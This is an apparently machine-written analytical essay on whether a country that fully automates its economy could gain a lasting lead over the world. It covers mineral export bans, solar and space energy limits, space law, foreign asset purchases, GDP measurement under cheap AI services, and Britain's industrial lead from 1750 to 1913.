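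The number of sellers matters as much as the size of the deposits. Copper comes from Chile, Congo, Peru and many other countries, so a buyer refused by one can go to another. But Congo mines 73% of the world's cobalt. In 2025 it stopped exporting cobalt for several months because prices were low, then set quotas that limit exports in 2026 and 2027 to about 42% of its current output. The London price rose by about 27%. Congo wanted to earn more, and its policy had little to do with politics, but it shows that a dominant seller can restrict supply on its own. Battery makers can switch to designs without cobalt, which will limit how far Congo can raise the price.

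A country that bans exports must also be able to afford the lost sales. Chile mined copper worth about $51 billion in 2025 at the London price, roughly a seventh of its GDP, so it could not refuse a large customer for long. The United States imported only about $66 million worth of germanium metal and dioxide that year from all countries combined, so a ban costs China almost nothing, but American makers of infrared lenses may have no good alternative. Export bans therefore work better with cheap materials that are hard to replace than with expensive ones, and China has mostly restricted the cheap kind.

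The seller's need for the leader's goods could matter most under full automation. Countries with ore would want the leader's robots and AI, and Forethought's essay predicts large gains from trade because AI does its most valuable work alongside raw materials and factories spread around the world. A mining country that refused to sell could lose customers and the machines that would let it grow. Chile or Peru might therefore sell on good terms and take a share of the gains through higher prices, as in the worked example. A rival such as China, which could build its own robots, would lose much less by refusing.

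An embargo's success would also depend on timing. Commenting on the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo thought a blockade might fail to stop even a small leader, depending on how many factories and raw materials it takes to start an advanced robot economy. If the first generation of robots needed only a few thousand tons of rare-earth magnets, a leader could buy them in advance, and its rivals might not notice. The leader would need much more to build 100 times as many robots, and by then every supplier would know what the materials were for.

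## Whether a lead could be made permanent

A country that led because of faster technological progress could lose its lead once there was little left to discover. Davidson argues in the Forethought essay that if the United States came to produce 90% of world output because its technology was far ahead, it would still eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the other countries would then catch up.

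The follower could catch up abruptly. In the earlier example of accelerating growth, it stays 16 years and eight months behind the leader. Suppose that neither country's output can rise above 100 times the leader's starting level. The leader reaches that limit in year 33 and stops growing. It has more than 90% of their combined output for about 15 years, and then its share falls from 90% to 50% in less than three years as the follower goes through the same final burst of growth.

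The ceiling might also differ between countries, because they would have different amounts of land even if techniques spread to all of them. If output came to depend on solar energy, each country's final share of world output would depend on how much land it had for panels. The United States and China each have about 6% of the world's land. Either could dominate the world economy for decades and still end up with a smaller share than it has today, unless it obtained land or energy beyond its borders.

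### How much room there is on Earth

People use about 18 terawatts of energy, and solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000, or roughly 330 times as much, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, from a series by the physicist Damon Binder. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. That would require capturing more than half the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, including the sea, so Binder's lower figure is safer. The table assumes that energy use grows as fast as output.

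| Source of energy | Energy compared with today | Doublings needed | Years at 18% growth | Years if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on all land | about 330 times | 8 | 35 | 8 |
| Forethought's limit for solar power on Earth | 3,000 times | 12 | 48 | 12 |
| Solar energy throughout the solar system | a billion times more again | 41 | 174 | 41 |

Output could rise further if producing each dollar of it took less energy. But shortages of materials could stop growth sooner, since covering all land with solar panels and their cables would take more copper than geologists think the Earth's deposits hold. Nuclear power would not raise the limit much, because all its heat would be new to the planet, while solar panels mostly redirect energy that already arrives from the sun. If nuclear plants supplied 70 times as much energy as people use today, their heat would warm the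 planet about two thirds as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

How soon the leader reached these limits would depend partly on how long a solar panel takes to produce the energy used to make it. A solar-powered economy cannot grow faster than its panels can supply the energy to make new ones. Binder calculates that with today's panels, a fully automated economy could double about every 17 months at best. With very thin panels built to last a single year, the energy system could double in ten days to a month. He adds that chips and robots have longer supply chains and might hold growth back more than energy does. In a podcast about the series, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the headline estimate for the whole economy is one doubling a year.

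At that speed the leader would have roughly a decade of growth on Earth before it needed energy from space. On Davidson's growth curve, a bloc that had 51% of world output when it split from the others would need to grow 196-fold to reach 90%, which is within even the lower limit. Davidson therefore suspects that a country could gain a decisive lead without leaving Earth, though he is unsure. Space would matter more for keeping the lead than for gaining it.

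### Claiming energy in space

Davidson's second argument is that a country could use a temporary lead in technology, wealth or weapons to claim resources that nobody owns yet, such as the high seas, unpatented ideas and, above all, solar energy in space. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output. A country that claimed most of the rest would no longer need better technology to stay ahead.

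One of his two claims is that a leader could preserve its share. A country with 90% of world output could pay for 90% of the rockets and robots, and might claim 90% of the new energy. Its share would stay at 90% even after the others had caught up in technology, because they would have only a tenth of the energy to run their machines.

The other claim is that a leader could increase its share, for example if a country with 60% of output took more than 90% of the solar system's energy. The leader would need some advantage from being first, and Davidson leaves open whether one exists. Other countries that foresaw this result would have strong reasons to claim their part, although the leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

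A country could gain a lasting advantage by expanding into space first. Suppose two countries send equally large sets of self-copying machines into space at different times, and both sets double at the same pace until nothing is left to claim. The earlier set will have grown by the time the later one arrives, and the ratio between them will stay the same from then on.

| Time machines take to double | Leader's final share with a 6-month lead | With a 1-year lead | With a 3-year lead |
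|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 59% | 67% | 89% |
| 3 months | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1 month | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A follower can catch up on Earth because nobody else has used up its land in the meantime, but in space the leader might have taken nearly everything by the time the follower arrived.

The follower could make up for a late start by sending more machines. If machines doubled every three months, it could cancel a one-year lead by sending 16 times as many. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stone imagines a country or company spending $500 million on solar collectors in space, which power the mining and building of more collectors. After four years it has about 80 times as many, so a rival would have to spend $40 billion to match it. Stone thinks the rival might not be able to build and launch that much equipment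 in time. But $40 billion is little more than 0.1% of American output, so any large economy could afford to try.

One commenter on the post argues that a year's lead would be decisive, and that this is why no country with the necessary technology would let a rival get one. Secrecy might help the leader. Stone suggests a company could pass off its collectors as part of an asteroid-mining business, but puts the chance of this working at only about 20%, and even then only for a short time.

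### What it would take to build and to exclude

A swarm of collectors around the Sun, often called a Dyson swarm, would start to matter long before it was complete. A thousandth of the Sun's output is about 20 billion times as much energy as people use now. (Stone's figure for a thousandth of a swarm, 700 million times, is too low.)

Estimates of how long it would take vary widely. Stone expects a full swarm to take 20 to 60 years, and concedes that this is a subjective judgement. The estimate draws partly on a 2013 design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which mining takes 31 years and yields 99% of its material in the last four. The design allows five years to build each collector, but automated factories might need only days or weeks. The commenter who thinks a year's lead would be decisive also calculates that a million-ton colony that doubled every month could take Mercury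 apart in about four years, ignoring problems such as waste heat.

A million tons is nearly 70 times the mass of everything people now have in orbit. At roughly today's price of $2,000 a kilogram, launching it even to low orbit would cost about $2 trillion. Launching 1,000 tons would cost a thousandth as much, and the equipment would need only ten more doublings to reach a million tons, so launch costs would not stop a rich country for long. Building the machinery would be harder. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself on Earth, let alone on an asteroid, under constant radiation and far from any repair crew. A sceptical reader of Stone's post says today's research is as far from such a factory as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery plant. He thinks closing the gap would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could hide.

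Even a leader that got there first would have to keep others out, unless it used up everything before they came. It might try to block launches by filling the orbits around Earth with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note by Fin Moorhouse, estimates the chance that debris will destroy a rocket on its way out as:

chance of failure = 1 − e^(−n × σ × v × T)

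Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the speed of fragments relative to it, and T is the time it spends among them. Satellites spend years in these orbits, but a rocket passes through in about eight minutes, so its chance of being hit today is about one in two million. If debris became 500,000 times as dangerous, about 78% of launches would still get through, and each successful one would cost at least 28% more.

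In Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Moorhouse thinks that around a million tons of debris, in the worst sizes and at the worst heights, would stop conventional launches. But shielding would help, the fragments would gradually fall back to Earth, and other countries would see the leader launching the debris. The leader would also need a settlement in space that could survive without supplies from Earth, since the debris would block its own rockets too. Moorhouse adds that there may be better ways to block launches, and that armed forces probably already study how to shoot down missiles as they take off.

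The leader might also block other countries' sunlight. Stone points out that a country could shade a rival's collectors by placing its own closer to the Sun. This would favour the country with the most heat-resistant design, which might be the latecomer.

### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined, would not stop the leading country from collecting most of the Sun's energy. Article II bars countries from appropriating outer space by claiming sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. But Article I leaves every country free to use space, and Article VIII lets owners keep title to objects launched there. Panels orbiting the Sun would occupy no territory, so their owner would not need to claim any.

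The treaty also has no court to enforce it. When Colombia, which has long claimed the stretch of orbit above its territory, declared that the treaty did not contradict its rights, Germany replied that the declaration had no legal effect, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Such objections are the usual remedy, and they would have less effect on a country with most of the world's output. A country can also leave the treaty with one year's notice.

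The rules on mining are looser still. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. More than 50 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding American-led set of principles under which extracting resources does not in itself count as national appropriation. China and Russia have not signed. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill notes that nobody has settled which private uses of space resources would break the treaty. He suggests that governments could agree now on limits that would take effect only later, for example once the space economy reached 1% of Earth's.

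Companies have started on small versions of the technology. In *The Wrong Stuff*, an interview about the space industry, Jay says that Google is working on solar-powered computing in orbit and that SpaceX has applied to launch a million satellites as data centres for AI. If each satellite generated 100 kilowatts, together they would produce about half a percent of the energy people use today.

The deep seabed has stricter rules. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, minerals beyond national waters are the common heritage of mankind, and members need a contract from the International Seabed Authority to mine them. A rich country's company may have to offer two sites of equal value, one of which the Authority reserves for developing countries. A similar rule for space would prevent a leader from claiming resources in proportion to its output. But the United States never joined the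 convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences under an American law of 1980, including for the seabed beyond national waters. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied under that law through its American subsidiary.

### Buying what other countries own

A leader could also buy resources that already have owners. If the United States spent a tenth of today's output each year on foreign assets, it would need about a century to buy the roughly $300 trillion of factories, buildings and equipment that other countries have. If its output had risen 27-fold, a tenth of it each year would buy them in less than four years at today's prices.

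By then most of those factories would not be worth buying, because robots could build better ones. But land, ore and good sites for power plants would hold their value, and their owners would raise prices as demand grew. A leader that wanted them cheaply would have to buy early, before its growth made it rich.

Owning land abroad would also leave the leader exposed to host governments, which can tax a mine or a field heavily because it cannot be moved to another country. Suppose growth has stopped, all income comes from land, and the leader has 6% of the world's land within its borders and owns half of the land elsewhere. Without foreign taxes, it would receive 53% of world income. If host governments took half of its foreign income, it would receive about 30%.

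Host countries could also take foreign-owned assets outright. In 1971 Chile's congress voted unanimously to nationalise the country's large copper mines, in which the American companies Anaconda and Kennecott held large stakes. The Chilean government deducted what it called excess profits from the compensation and concluded that it owed the companies nothing for the biggest mines. The American economy was about 100 times the size of Chile's, and the US government cut off credit and secretly supported the Chilean government's opponents. The generals who seized power in 1973 paid compensation but kept the mines, and the Chilean state still owns them.

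When a country takes control of a foreign-owned company, the owner's government can sometimes retaliate effectively. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands with a Chinese owner. China blocked exports of the company's chips, European carmakers ran short, and the Dutch suspended their order within weeks. China succeeded because it controlled chips that the Dutch and their neighbours needed immediately. A leading country that supplied the world's robots and AI would be able to put the same pressure on many more countries.

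The leading country could avoid foreign taxes by buying territory, as the United States did when it paid Russia $7.2 million for Alaska in 1867. Such sales have become very rare, and Denmark has repeatedly refused to sell Greenland. A government that expected land to become the scarcest resource in the world would have even more reason to refuse.

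## How to measure a country's weight when services become cheap

AI will probably automate office work before physical work. The first country to automate could then increase its output of software, research and advice much faster than its output of food, steel or houses, and the price of those services would fall as their supply grew. Statisticians need prices to add services and goods together, so the country's share of world output would depend on whether they used prices from before or after the fall.

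### How prices change the leader's share

Suppose two countries each produce 50 units of cognitive services, such as legal advice or engineering design, and 50 units of physical goods. Every unit costs 1, so each country has half of the combined output. AI then lets one country, the leader, produce 5,000 units of services, and no other quantity changes.

At the old prices, the leader's output is worth 5,050 and the follower's 100, so the leader's share is 98%. If the price of services falls to a hundredth of its old level, the leader's services are worth only 50 again. Its total output is then worth 100 and the follower's 50.5, so its share is 66%. If the price falls to a thousandth of its old level, the outputs are worth 55 and 50, and the leader's share is 52%.

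The 98% compares how much the two countries make. It better shows what the leader could do with its services at home, such as running thousands of research projects at once or designing new weapons. The lower figures compare what the two countries earn, and so what they could buy from each other or elsewhere. If both countries wanted the same copper mine, the leader could bid twice as much as the follower if services fell to a hundredth of their original price, but only 10% more if they fell to a thousandth.

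Under the demand formula from the trade examples, the leader would have 93% of world income at the new prices if the elasticity between services and goods were 2, and about 75% if it were 1. A fall in the price of services to a hundredth of its old level corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.85, and a fall to a thousandth corresponds to about 0.57. If people can't easily swap services for goods, the leader's share of income moves towards its share of whatever is still scarce. In this example that is goods, and the leader has half of them.

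The leader's share would be large at any of these prices if it also made more physical goods. With 500 units of goods instead of 50, its share would be 98% at the old prices and 91% with services at a thousandth of their old price. Whether the leader outgrows the rest of the world would therefore depend more on robots than on chatbots. But if robots made manufactured goods cheap too, the leader's share would again depend on which prices were used, because land and ore would then be the scarce inputs.

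### Market exchange rates and purchasing power parity

Prices also differ between countries, and a dollar changed into yuan buys roughly twice as much in China as in America. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart of the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts, puts American output in 2026 at $32.6 trillion and Chinese output at $21.6 trillion at market exchange rates. That gives America about 25% of world output and China about 17%, compared with about 15% and 20% at purchasing power parity (PPP).

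Market exchange rates better show what a country can buy abroad, such as oil, chipmaking equipment or foreign companies, but they also move for reasons unrelated to production. If the yuan rose by 20% against every other currency, China's share of world GDP would go from 17% to more than 19%, even if its output did not change. PPP better shows what a country can do with its own workers and materials, such as building power stations or paying soldiers.

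The choice between PPP and market exchange rates affects growth figures as well as shares. In April 2026 the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year with countries weighted by PPP and 2.6% with market exchange rates, because fast-growing countries like India count for more at PPP. Writers don't always say which they are using. The White House paper on the Great Divergence says that the European Union fell from 27% of world GDP in 1980 to 14% in 2025, but doesn't specify the measure. The 14% matches the EU's share at PPP, while its share at market exchange rates is about 18%.

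A ban on exporting AI services could greatly widen the gap between the two measures. Suppose the leader in the example keeps its 5,000 units of services at home, where they cost a hundredth of the old price. The follower's 50 units still cost 1 each, and physical goods cost the same in both countries because they trade them. At market exchange rates, each country's output is worth 50 + 50 = 100, although the leader makes a hundred times as many services as the follower.

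A PPP comparison would show the difference. The leader's output is 1.98 times the follower's at the leader's prices and 50.5 times at the follower's prices. Statisticians usually take the geometric mean of the two ratios, the square root of 1.98 × 50.5, which is 10. That gives the leader 91% of their combined output. A government that banned AI exports to get ahead might therefore see little change in its country's share at market exchange rates, even as its share at PPP rose.

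But PPP figures are slow to arrive. They rest on surveys that collect the prices of thousands of products in most countries, and the World Bank did not publish the 2021 results until 2024. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Database April 2002* (2002) explains that the IMF builds its PPP weights from other organisations' work. Between surveys, statisticians extrapolate from each country's inflation. An economy that doubled every year would grow eightfold in the three years between a survey and its results.

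Official statistics are already less reliable when prices change very fast. The IMF warns readers to treat its figures for Venezuela with caution, partly because of hyperinflation, and leaves the country's consumer prices out of all its group averages. Full automation would instead lower the relative price of services, perhaps just as quickly.

### Why a booming sector can lose its weight

Many countries use a chained index to avoid relying on one year's prices. Statisticians measure each year's growth with prices from that year and the year before, then multiply the yearly results. A product's influence on growth in any year therefore depends on its share of spending at the time.

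Suppose the leader's services grow by 58% a year for ten years, from 50 units to 5,000, while their price falls by 37% a year, to a hundredth of its starting level. The leader's spending on services then stays the same, so services always make up half of its output. Its real GDP grows by 26% a year, which makes it ten times as large after ten years.

If the price of services instead halves every year, it ends at about a thousandth of its starting level. Services fall from half of the value of the leader's output to 9%, so real GDP growth slows from 24% in the first year to only about 5% in the last, although the output of services is still rising by 58%. Over the ten years, real GDP rises only 3.3-fold.

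| How the leader's share is calculated | Services fall to a hundredth of their price | Services fall to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| All output at the old prices | 98% | 98% |
| Starting share, carried forward with chained growth | 91% | 77% |
| All output at the new prices | 66% | 52% |

Multiplying a country's share today by forecast growth rates gives a figure like those in the middle row. Measured growth could match the forecast while the country's share of world income stayed much lower than that figure.

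Countries also use different methods. According to the IMF, Australia, Canada and France chain their GDP figures, but China values output at the fixed prices of a base year, 2015. If China's AI services boomed, its statisticians would keep valuing them at 2015 prices until they adopted a newer base year. The same boom would then produce a higher growth rate in China's figures than in Canada's, and readers could mistake the difference in method for a widening lead.

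### Gains that the statistics miss

These calculations assume that statisticians know how much prices have fallen, which is hard to measure when products also get better. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, estimated how efficiently people have made light since Babylonian times to work out its true price. People buy fuel for the light it gives, and a better lamp gives more light from the same fuel. He found that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century. Over roughly 190 years, that is an error of nearly 4% a year.

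If the price of AI services fell a hundredfold but statisticians recorded only a tenfold fall, they would count 500 units of services instead of 5,000. The leader's chained growth over the ten years would be measured as 3.2-fold instead of tenfold. Its 66% share at the new prices would not change, because it is calculated from what people actually paid.

Light suits this kind of study because engineers can measure it in lumens, but legal advice and diagnoses have no similar unit. The Economist's *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) argues that measurement has become harder in rich economies because they produce more made-to-order services and put more weight on the quality of experience. AI would produce huge quantities of such services, each tailored to a single user.

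Some services may have no price at all. If a company offers a chatbot for free, its use adds nothing directly to GDP, however much it helps people. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, expects that the price of an abundant digital good could approach zero even when its benefit is immense, while a scarce or monopolised input could command a high price and make people worse off. Ruan lists energy, land, minerals and computing infrastructure among the things that may stay scarce.

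In the worked example, a leader with a monopoly on services could raise its share of world GDP by producing a tenth as much. At an elasticity of 0.57, selling all 5,000 units of services pushes their price down to a thousandth of its original level and gives the leader 52% of combined output. If it sold only 500 units, the price would fall to about a twentieth of its original level, and the leader's share would be 59%.

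Ruan proposes to value things by how much they add to people's lasting ability to live well, and to treat prices and GDP as partial signals of that value. The paper is conceptual and doesn't model prices. Its standard would suit a government deciding how to use abundance, but would be a poor measure of one country's power over another, because a fleet of military drones could make a country very powerful without improving anyone's life.

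### Output at home and income from abroad

Gross national income (GNI) is GDP plus what a country's people and firms earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country. The two are usually close, but full automation could widen the gap between them, because a factory without workers pays no wages to local people.

Suppose the world produces 100, and the leader makes 40 of that at home. The leader's firms also own half of the factories in the rest of the world, and those factories produce 30. If a third of that 30 goes to the owners and the rest to workers, the leader earns 10 from abroad and has 50% of world income. If machines do all the work, almost all of the 30 goes to the owners, and the leader has nearly 70% of world income before host-country taxes, while still producing only 40% of world output.

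Ireland already shows how far output and income can diverge. The IMF records Irish growth of 16.3% in 2021 and 12.3% in 2025, but the Irish people did not get richer nearly that fast. American drug and technology companies book large profits there, and in 2025 drug makers rushed to export to the United States before new tariffs. The effect is so large that the *World Economic Outlook* (IMF, 2026) gives a growth figure for the euro area "excluding Ireland". Ireland's statistics office publishes a modified measure of national income that excludes much of this activity and comes to less than 60% of GDP.

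If foreign shareholders held a large part of the American AI companies, some of the profits from an American boom would go to them, and American income would rise by less than American output. At the end of 2024, foreigners owned about $26 trillion more in American assets than Americans owned abroad. The IMF classes China as a net creditor, which means it owns more abroad than foreigners own in China. More of a Chinese lead in output might therefore become Chinese income, although much of what China owns abroad is low-yielding government debt rather than factories.

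### Measures that don't depend on GDP

Physical quantities avoid many of these problems. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he judged his province's economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because he didn't trust its GDP figures. The table compares some measures for the two most likely leaders. The industry figures are rounded and mostly from 2023 or 2024.

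| Share of the world total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | 25% | 17% |
| GDP at PPP | 15% | 20% |
| Exports of goods and services | 10% | 12% |
| Manufacturing output, in dollars | about 17% | about 28% |
| Electricity generation | about 14% | about 32% |
| Steel production | about 4% | more than half |
| Machine tool production, in dollars | about a tenth | about a third |
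| AI computing capacity | 31% or 74%, depending on the estimate | 39% in the estimate that gives the United States 31% |
| Land | 6% | 6% |

China already dominates steel production but has not outgrown the rest of the world. The White House estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and makes only 4% of its steel. An economy of robots would need both chips and metal, so neither figure alone is a good guide to which country could build one.

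Each measure has a weakness. Manufacturing output and machine tools are usually measured in dollars, so they would understate the output of a leader whose robots became cheap. Steel is measured in tons, but a country can use much of it for blocks of flats that add nothing to its industry, and an advanced economy might use lighter materials. Electricity is probably the best single physical measure, since nearly every machine and chip needs it and its units are the same everywhere. But it misses gains in efficiency, so if the leader's chips did ten times as much work per kilowatt-hour, its electricity use might hardly change while its output of services rose sharply.

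Investment is the official statistic closest to Kokotajlo's idea of weighting output by its usefulness for further growth. EAC-PM's *The World in PPP* (2026), a paper by the Indian prime minister's economic advisers, finds that China's share of world investment rose from 6.4% in 1992 to almost 30%. China produces about a fifth of world output at PPP, so the share of its output that it invests is about one and a half times the world average. India's share of world investment rose from 2.2% to 10.8%, which exceeds its share of world saving, so foreigners finance part of India's investment and will receive part of the returns.

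But investment also counts housing and roads, so a country could lead the world in it for decades by building flats that nobody needed.

### What would show a lead first

A lead would probably show first in spending on AI, before any gain in productivity. The White House puts private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024 at over $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the European Union. It also notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. GDP rises sooner than productivity because building data centres counts as output. The White House calculates that AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, before firms had gained anything from using what they had built.

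Computing capacity would follow soon after, but a lead in it could disappear quickly. If the United States had 74% of the world's capacity and added none for 20 months, while everyone else's doubled every ten months, its share would fall to about 42%. A large share is most useful if the country uses it to get ahead in something that takes others longer to build.

A lead would take longer to appear in a country's share of world electricity generation. Data centres use about 4% of American electricity. If they used ten times as much and nothing else changed, the American share of world generation would rise only from 14% to about 18%. A big change in that share would mean that the boom had spread from data centres to factories, mines and transport. By then, production of machine tools and industrial robots would probably have been growing fast for some years, because machines must be built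 before they can use power.

If China led through physical automation instead, its lead could appear first in robots, machine tools and electricity, while its share of computing might still look ordinary. Other governments that watched only AI models and chips could miss it.

The leader's share of land and ore would change last, if it changed at all. A rising share would show that the leader had begun to turn its output into lasting control. A mine's location would be a poor guide to who controls it. Statistics credit cobalt mined in Congo to Congo, but Chinese companies own all or part of most of the large cobalt mines there. To track the leader's control over materials, a government would need to know who owned the mines and who had contracts for their output, and governments do not collect those figures as regularly as they collect GDP.

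## Britain's industrial lead, 1750 to 1913

Britain industrialised decades before any other country, so it is the closest historical case to a country that automates first. Davidson uses Britain's example to argue that a modern leader could come to produce more than half of world output. Economic historians have estimated most countries' output at common prices, so we can follow Britain's share of world output over two centuries.

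| Measure | 18th century | Early 19th century | Late 19th century | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world GDP | 2.9% (1700) | 5.2% (1820) | 9.0% (1870) | 8.2% |
| Share of world manufacturing | 1.9% (1750) | 4.3% (1800) | 22.9% (1880) | 13.6% |
| GDP per head, as a multiple of Germany's | 1.4 (1700) | 1.6 (1820) | 1.7 (1870) | 1.3 |
| GDP per head, as a multiple of America's | 2.4 (1700) | 1.4 (1820) | 1.3 (1870) | 0.9 |

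The GDP figures come from Angus Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) and cover the United Kingdom, which then included all of Ireland. The manufacturing shares are the economic historian Paul Bairoch's 1982 estimates, which Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* tabulates up to 1900.

Britain never came close to producing half of the world's output, and never had the largest economy. In 1870 China produced almost twice as much as Britain, and India about a third more. Britain ruled India by then, but the two together produced 21% of world output, the same as in 1820, because India's share had fallen by as much as Britain's had risen.

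### How reliable the figures are

Maddison started from each country's 1990 output, in 1990 prices, and worked backwards using estimates of its growth. Errors in the growth rates add up over a long period, and 1990 prices are poorly suited to valuing the goods of 1820. He warned that his figures for years before 1820 involve more conjecture. His earlier table, *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, gives shares within 0.1 percentage points of the later ones for 1870 and 1913, but it uses the same method, so the agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy.

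Britain's share of world output also depends on how poor Asia was. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that average incomes in China and Japan were probably comparable to those in western Europe even in the late eighteenth century. If people in China and India had earned as much as western Europeans in 1820, Britain's share would have been 3.4% instead of 5.2%. Maddison found Pomeranz's view unconvincing, partly because western Europe was three times as urban as China in 1800 and its people lived longer.

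The manufacturing shares are less reliable, especially the early ones. Bairoch's estimates give China and South Asia 57% of world manufacturing in 1750, nearly all of it handmade, and nobody counted the cloth that Asian households wove. Maddison complained that Bairoch's estimates of national income often rested on unpublished "personal estimates", with the least documentation for Asia and Latin America. The figures for 1880 and later are probably better, because by then factories made much more of the total.

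The comparison with American incomes is the most disputed. Maddison's estimates put Britain ahead until after 1900. But the economic historian Leandro Prados put British income per head slightly below America's as early as 1820. He estimated past price levels from how prices were related to trade, country size and other factors after 1950. *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates*, a blog post from Capital as Power, describes a newer series that adjusts both countries' incomes to match direct comparisons for 1872 and 1910. In that series, the two countries had the same income per head until about 1870, when America pulled away. The results depend heavily on which year's prices researchers use, and Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* examines the biases that three sets of prices introduce.

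### When the lead opened and closed

Bairoch also estimated industrial output per head, on a scale where Britain in 1900 equals 100. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* reprints the results. In 1750 Britain scored 10, and Belgium and France scored 9. By 1800 Britain scored 16 and Belgium, the next highest, scored 10. The gap was widest around 1860, when Britain scored 64, Belgium 28, the United States 21 and Germany 15. At about the same time, Britain overtook China as the country with the largest manufacturing output.

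Britain's lead in income came later. On Maddison's figures, the Dutch were still slightly richer than the British in 1820. The date when Britain lost its lead also depends on the measure. The table assumes steady growth between the years for which there are estimates.

| Measure | When the United States passed Britain | When Germany passed Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | about 1871 | about 1907 |
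| Share of world manufacturing | early 1890s | between 1900 and 1913 |
| Industrial output per head | between 1900 and 1913 | not by 1913 |
| GDP per head | between 1900 and 1913, or about 1870 in the newer series | not by 1913 |

Stephen Broadberry, an economic historian at Oxford, found that American manufacturing workers already produced more per person than British ones by the middle of the nineteenth century. Britain was the world's largest manufacturer for only about 30 years, and for most of that time its factory workers were not the most productive.

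The lead was small partly because Britain grew slowly. Economists once thought British output grew by about 3% a year between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised this to about 2%, because cotton and iron grew very fast but were a small part of the economy, and most other industries changed little. Output per head grew more slowly still. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Broadberry estimates that it grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, enough to make the average person a little over twice as rich in 170 years. In his view, Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy rarely shrank.

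British income per head grew slowly, so even a long lead in time produced a modest gap in income. Germany reached Britain's 1870 income per head in about 1905, 35 years later. British income per head grew by about 1% a year over that period, which left the British about 40% richer than the Germans in 1905. If income per head had grown by 18% a year, the rate that Korinek and Suh calculate for full automation, a two-year lead would have produced the same gap, and a 35-year lead would have made the leader more than 300 times richer than the follower.

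### The eightfold rise

Davidson attributes an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output to the Industrial Revolution. According to a footnote in the Forethought essay, that rise, from 1% to 8%, took place between 1500 and 1900. A similar rise would take a country with a quarter of world output to about 72%.

Most of those four centuries came before the Industrial Revolution. On Maddison's figures, Britain's output had already grown 2.6-fold relative to the rest of the world's between 1500 and 1700. The next table applies Britain's rise over different periods to three possible leaders: a country with a quarter of world output, and the United States and China with their current shares at purchasing power parity (PPP).

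| Period | Rise in Britain's output relative to everyone else's | Final share for a leader starting at 25% | United States, starting at 15% | China, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1870 | 8.6-fold | 74% | 60% | 68% |
| 1700 to 1870 | 3.3-fold | 53% | 36% | 45% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 1.8-fold | 37% | 24% | 30% |
| 1870 to 1913 | fell by a tenth | 23% | 13% | 18% |

The PPP columns give the fairer comparison because Maddison also measured Britain's rise at common prices. Davidson's starting figure of 25% is America's share at market exchange rates. At common prices, neither country would reach half of world output by repeating Britain's rise from 1700 to 1870.

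The causes of Britain's rise also make it a poor guide. About half of the growth in its share of world output from 1500 to 1870 came from population, as its share of the world's people rose from 0.9% to 2.5%. The rest came from income per head, which rose from about 1.3 times the world average to 3.6 times. Much of that income growth was catching up, since the Italians had been richer than the British in 1500 and the Dutch were far richer in 1700. The United States has no richer large economy to catch up with. Its income per head at common prices is already about 3.4 times the world average, roughly where Britain's rise ended. For the country to produce 60% of world output, its income per head would have to reach about 14 times the average.

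Some of Britain's relative rise between 1820 and 1870 also reflects a fall of a sixth in China's output during decades of rebellion and war. Excluding China, Britain's output grew 1.4-fold relative to the rest of the world's, instead of 1.8-fold.

Using the United States instead of Britain as the precedent would also give a very different answer. American output rose about 20-fold relative to the rest of the world's between 1820 and 1950. The same relative growth would take a country from a quarter of world output to 87%. But the United States gained land and tens of millions of immigrants over that period, and in 1950 many of its rivals were still recovering from a world war. Its share of world output then fell from 27% in 1950 to 21% in 2001.

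Davidson only claims that a rise like Britain's is plausible, and Britain's history shows that one country's share can grow several-fold. But the size of Britain's rise is little guide to a future leader's unless the same causes are present. For an automating economy, a better estimate would start from how fast the leader would grow and how many months or years other countries would lag. Depending on those numbers, the rise could be much larger than Britain's or almost zero.

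### Why the lead never became a majority

Britain had too few people to produce half of the world's output. It had 2.5% of the world's population in 1870, so it would have needed to produce about 40 times as much per person as the rest of the world. It produced about four times as much per person.

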